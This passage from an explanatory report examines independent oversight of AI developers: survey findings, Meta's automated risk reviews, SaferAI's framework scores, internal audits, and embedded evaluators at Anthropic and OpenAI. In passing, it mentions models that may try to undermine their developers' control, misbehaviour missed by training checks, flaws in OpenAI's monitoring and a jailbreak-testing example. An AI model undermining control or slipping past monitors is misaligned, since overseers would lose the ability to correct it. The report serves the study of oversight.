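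The survey also found that the odds of adversarial testing were 14 times as high where the company had a policy on generative AI. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, those odds would imply about 42% of people with one, which is 8.5 times the share rather than 14. Clear incentives went with more audits and adversarial testing, but had no clear link with protecting data or documenting a system, which one person can do alone. This fits the idea that product owners can run modest controls on their own but need support from management for expensive ones. However, the survey can't show what caused what, because a company that already cares about safety may adopt both policies and tests.

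The participants reported their own behavior, and those who volunteered for interviews may have been unusually interested in the subject. Google funded the research. Some survey answers also look careless, because the shares who chose "lack of clarity" and "none" as obstacles add up to 104%, so at least a dozen people must have chosen both. The study did not examine catastrophic risk directly, and people could qualify for it just by using a chatbot in their own work.

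### Meta's automated reviews

Some companies have made product reviews faster by taking people out of them. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, people had done almost all reviews of new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, checking, for example, whether a feature could violate privacy or harm children.

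Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team must then verify that it has met these requirements before launching. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people still handled novel and complex issues. But NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

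NPR reported on a plan and did not measure whether the reviews became worse. It also did not examine catastrophic risk specifically, though a review of AI safety could cover that risk.

An automated review can be as independent as a human one. Launch bonuses don't influence software, and it can apply the same rule however close the deadline is. But the product team supplies the answers and then confirms its own compliance, which weakens the check. If the coding agent's team saw open web access as a small convenience, it might answer "no" to a question about new network powers, and the software would approve the change.

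Random checks by people would be of limited help. If ten of 1,000 questionnaires omitted a serious change and reviewers rechecked a random 50, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Comparing the answers with the release system's record of new tools and permissions would work better.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

The most detailed evidence on independent checks at AI developers comes from the SaferAI review of twelve published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria from the risk management proposal by Campos and colleagues. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

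The table gives the overall and governance scores, along with two criteria that matter especially for independence: whether the company has an executive risk officer and whether internal auditors check its work.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% | 25% |
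| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

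A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. The governance gap is the most useful result for a company that wants to improve quickly, because appointing a risk officer or assigning work to auditors requires no scientific advance.

The twelve companies were much better at describing how they make decisions than at saying who would challenge those decisions. Six scored 75% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model. Seven scored 0% on internal audit, and all twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

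The scores cover only published commitments, and a large company may well have internal auditors whom its AI framework doesn't mention. The scores also give credit for a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could score well with a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. Companies can also break their commitments. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share its test results.

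SaferAI also developed the standard it used for scoring, and it helped G42 write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 got favorable treatment. The results cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced, and OpenAI is revising its framework. The table is therefore better evidence of what the industry had promised by 2025 than of how the companies compare now.

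### What an internal auditor would check

Suppose the coding agent's developer asked its internal auditors to review the 119 serious attempts. Without repeating the tests, the auditors could compare the testers' time sheets with the official record to see whether anyone had started an attempt that later disappeared from it. They could also read the logs of every attempt the team had excluded and ask an independent expert whether the reason was sound. If the team had discounted a breach on attempt 112, this would catch it, whereas an executive reading only the final report would never learn about it.

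Internal auditors can work all year and read confidential material without lengthy negotiations. But they are employees and may own shares in the company. They may also know little about jailbreaks, and if a company sends only accountants to check its session monitor, they will probably check only the paperwork. Lending the auditors a security expert from a team that had no part in building the agent would help.

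### OpenAI's Preparedness team

A company has to decide where in the organization its risk specialists should work. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI divided its Preparedness team's work among senior staff in existing teams in July 2026. As TNW points out, OpenAI denies disbanding the team but does not dispute that it divided the work this way, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

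OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of $1 trillion, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The company called the change streamlining. TNW counts Preparedness as the third safety group OpenAI has disbanded, after its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Jan Leike, who ran Superalignment before leaving in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favor of attractive products. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit makes a similar allegation about OpenAI's culture and describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

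None of this proves that commercial pressure caused the change. Nobody appears to have lost a job over it, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra just weeks later. Placing risk specialists beside engineers also has advantages. A specialist who attends the coding agent's design meetings would hear about open web access the day someone suggested it, while a central reviewer might not learn of it until weeks later, after engineers had built it and a salesperson had promised it to a customer.

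A central group can watch for risks that cross products, apply one standard everywhere, and keep a record of what the company has promised. Obsolete quoted a former OpenAI employee who "could never really tell what we had promised" on safety. A specialist whose pay and promotion depend on the head of a product also shares that person's interest in launching it.

This last problem depends more on who a specialist reports to than on which team they work in. The coding agent's developer could place a specialist in the product team but have a central group decide their pay, write their reviews and move them to another product every two years. Having two bosses is awkward, but the specialist would learn about changes early and could object without risking their bonus.

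OpenAI's arrangement may resemble this mixture, since its leaders for each area of risk report to its head of safety. But TNW reports that the company moved safety back into its research organization in July, so these leaders' independence also depends on how much pressure that organization is under to release models.

TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. OpenAI has done fairly well so far, as it spoke openly about delaying GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But this test can't detect pauses that should have happened and didn't. Finding those requires someone who can see the evidence and has no stake in the release.

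### METR staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outsiders that kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The company wants evaluators to hold no equity in the developer they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

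Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what they cover.

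Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. SecureBio has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company considers the comparison imperfect. The most important difference is that the government chooses a bank's examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. METR's main power is to publish, and it has no authority to stop a release.

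The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

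Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This is a serious weakness, particularly because METR found that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. But METR could disclose the redactions and describe which kinds of evidence they affected. Under the weaker terms common until then, readers might not have known that anything was missing.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

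OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own task and terms.

| Assessor | Main question | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their developers' control, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehavior that its own checks missed? | METR sets its priorities within that run. A broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
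| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks without payment, with a longer study planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What do the models' internal workings reveal during training? | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce's task is what the Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls confirmation, which means examining how a developer carried out its own assessments and whether they support its conclusions. This addresses people's tendency to judge their own tests kindly. Apollo and METR will also run their own experiments, which may find problems that OpenAI never thought to test for.

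Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the restrictions. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will report which requests OpenAI declined, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. The committee's access is valuable because it can act on evidence the public never sees.

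Apollo can also explain its limits publicly, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. Under the terms reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information but not of a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors but also gives it some control over the most candid evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

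Critics think the program falls well short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

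Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI. The criticism is fair about scope, but the article gives too little weight to the assessors' right to report what they could not see.

A more serious gap, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether it had, and OpenAI's framework scored 0% for internal audit. Employees might be able to fill the gap by talking to assessors, but OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. thezvi suggests that the firings could discourage others, whether or not they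 were justified.

Even limited access can be useful. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Outside checks on a single product

The assessments at both companies mostly cover models, training and internal use. A customer deciding whether to buy the coding agent would learn little from them about the agent's identity checks or the network addresses it can reach. The agent's developer would have to arrange a separate assessment of the product.

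An outside firm could still provide a useful check by running 30 of the 119 serious attempts itself and reading the records of the other 89. If the controls failed 10% of the time and the team had hidden it, the firm would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one breach. At a true failure rate of 5%, the chance would be 79%. Thirty attempts would be too few to show that the agent is within its limit of 2.5%, but they would make it risky for the team to misreport its results.

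The terms of the testing firm's contract matter as much as the tests. The board should choose the firm and receive its full report, so that the firm has no reason to please the product owner. The firm should be free to tell the board which requests for access the product team refused, and its fee should not depend on the result.

Even an unpaid assessor may want to be invited back. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will end around the time the two organizations settle the details of the longer study, so an unwelcome finding could put that study at risk. The coding agent's developer could reduce this pressure by hiring its outside firm for three years and letting only the board end the contract early.
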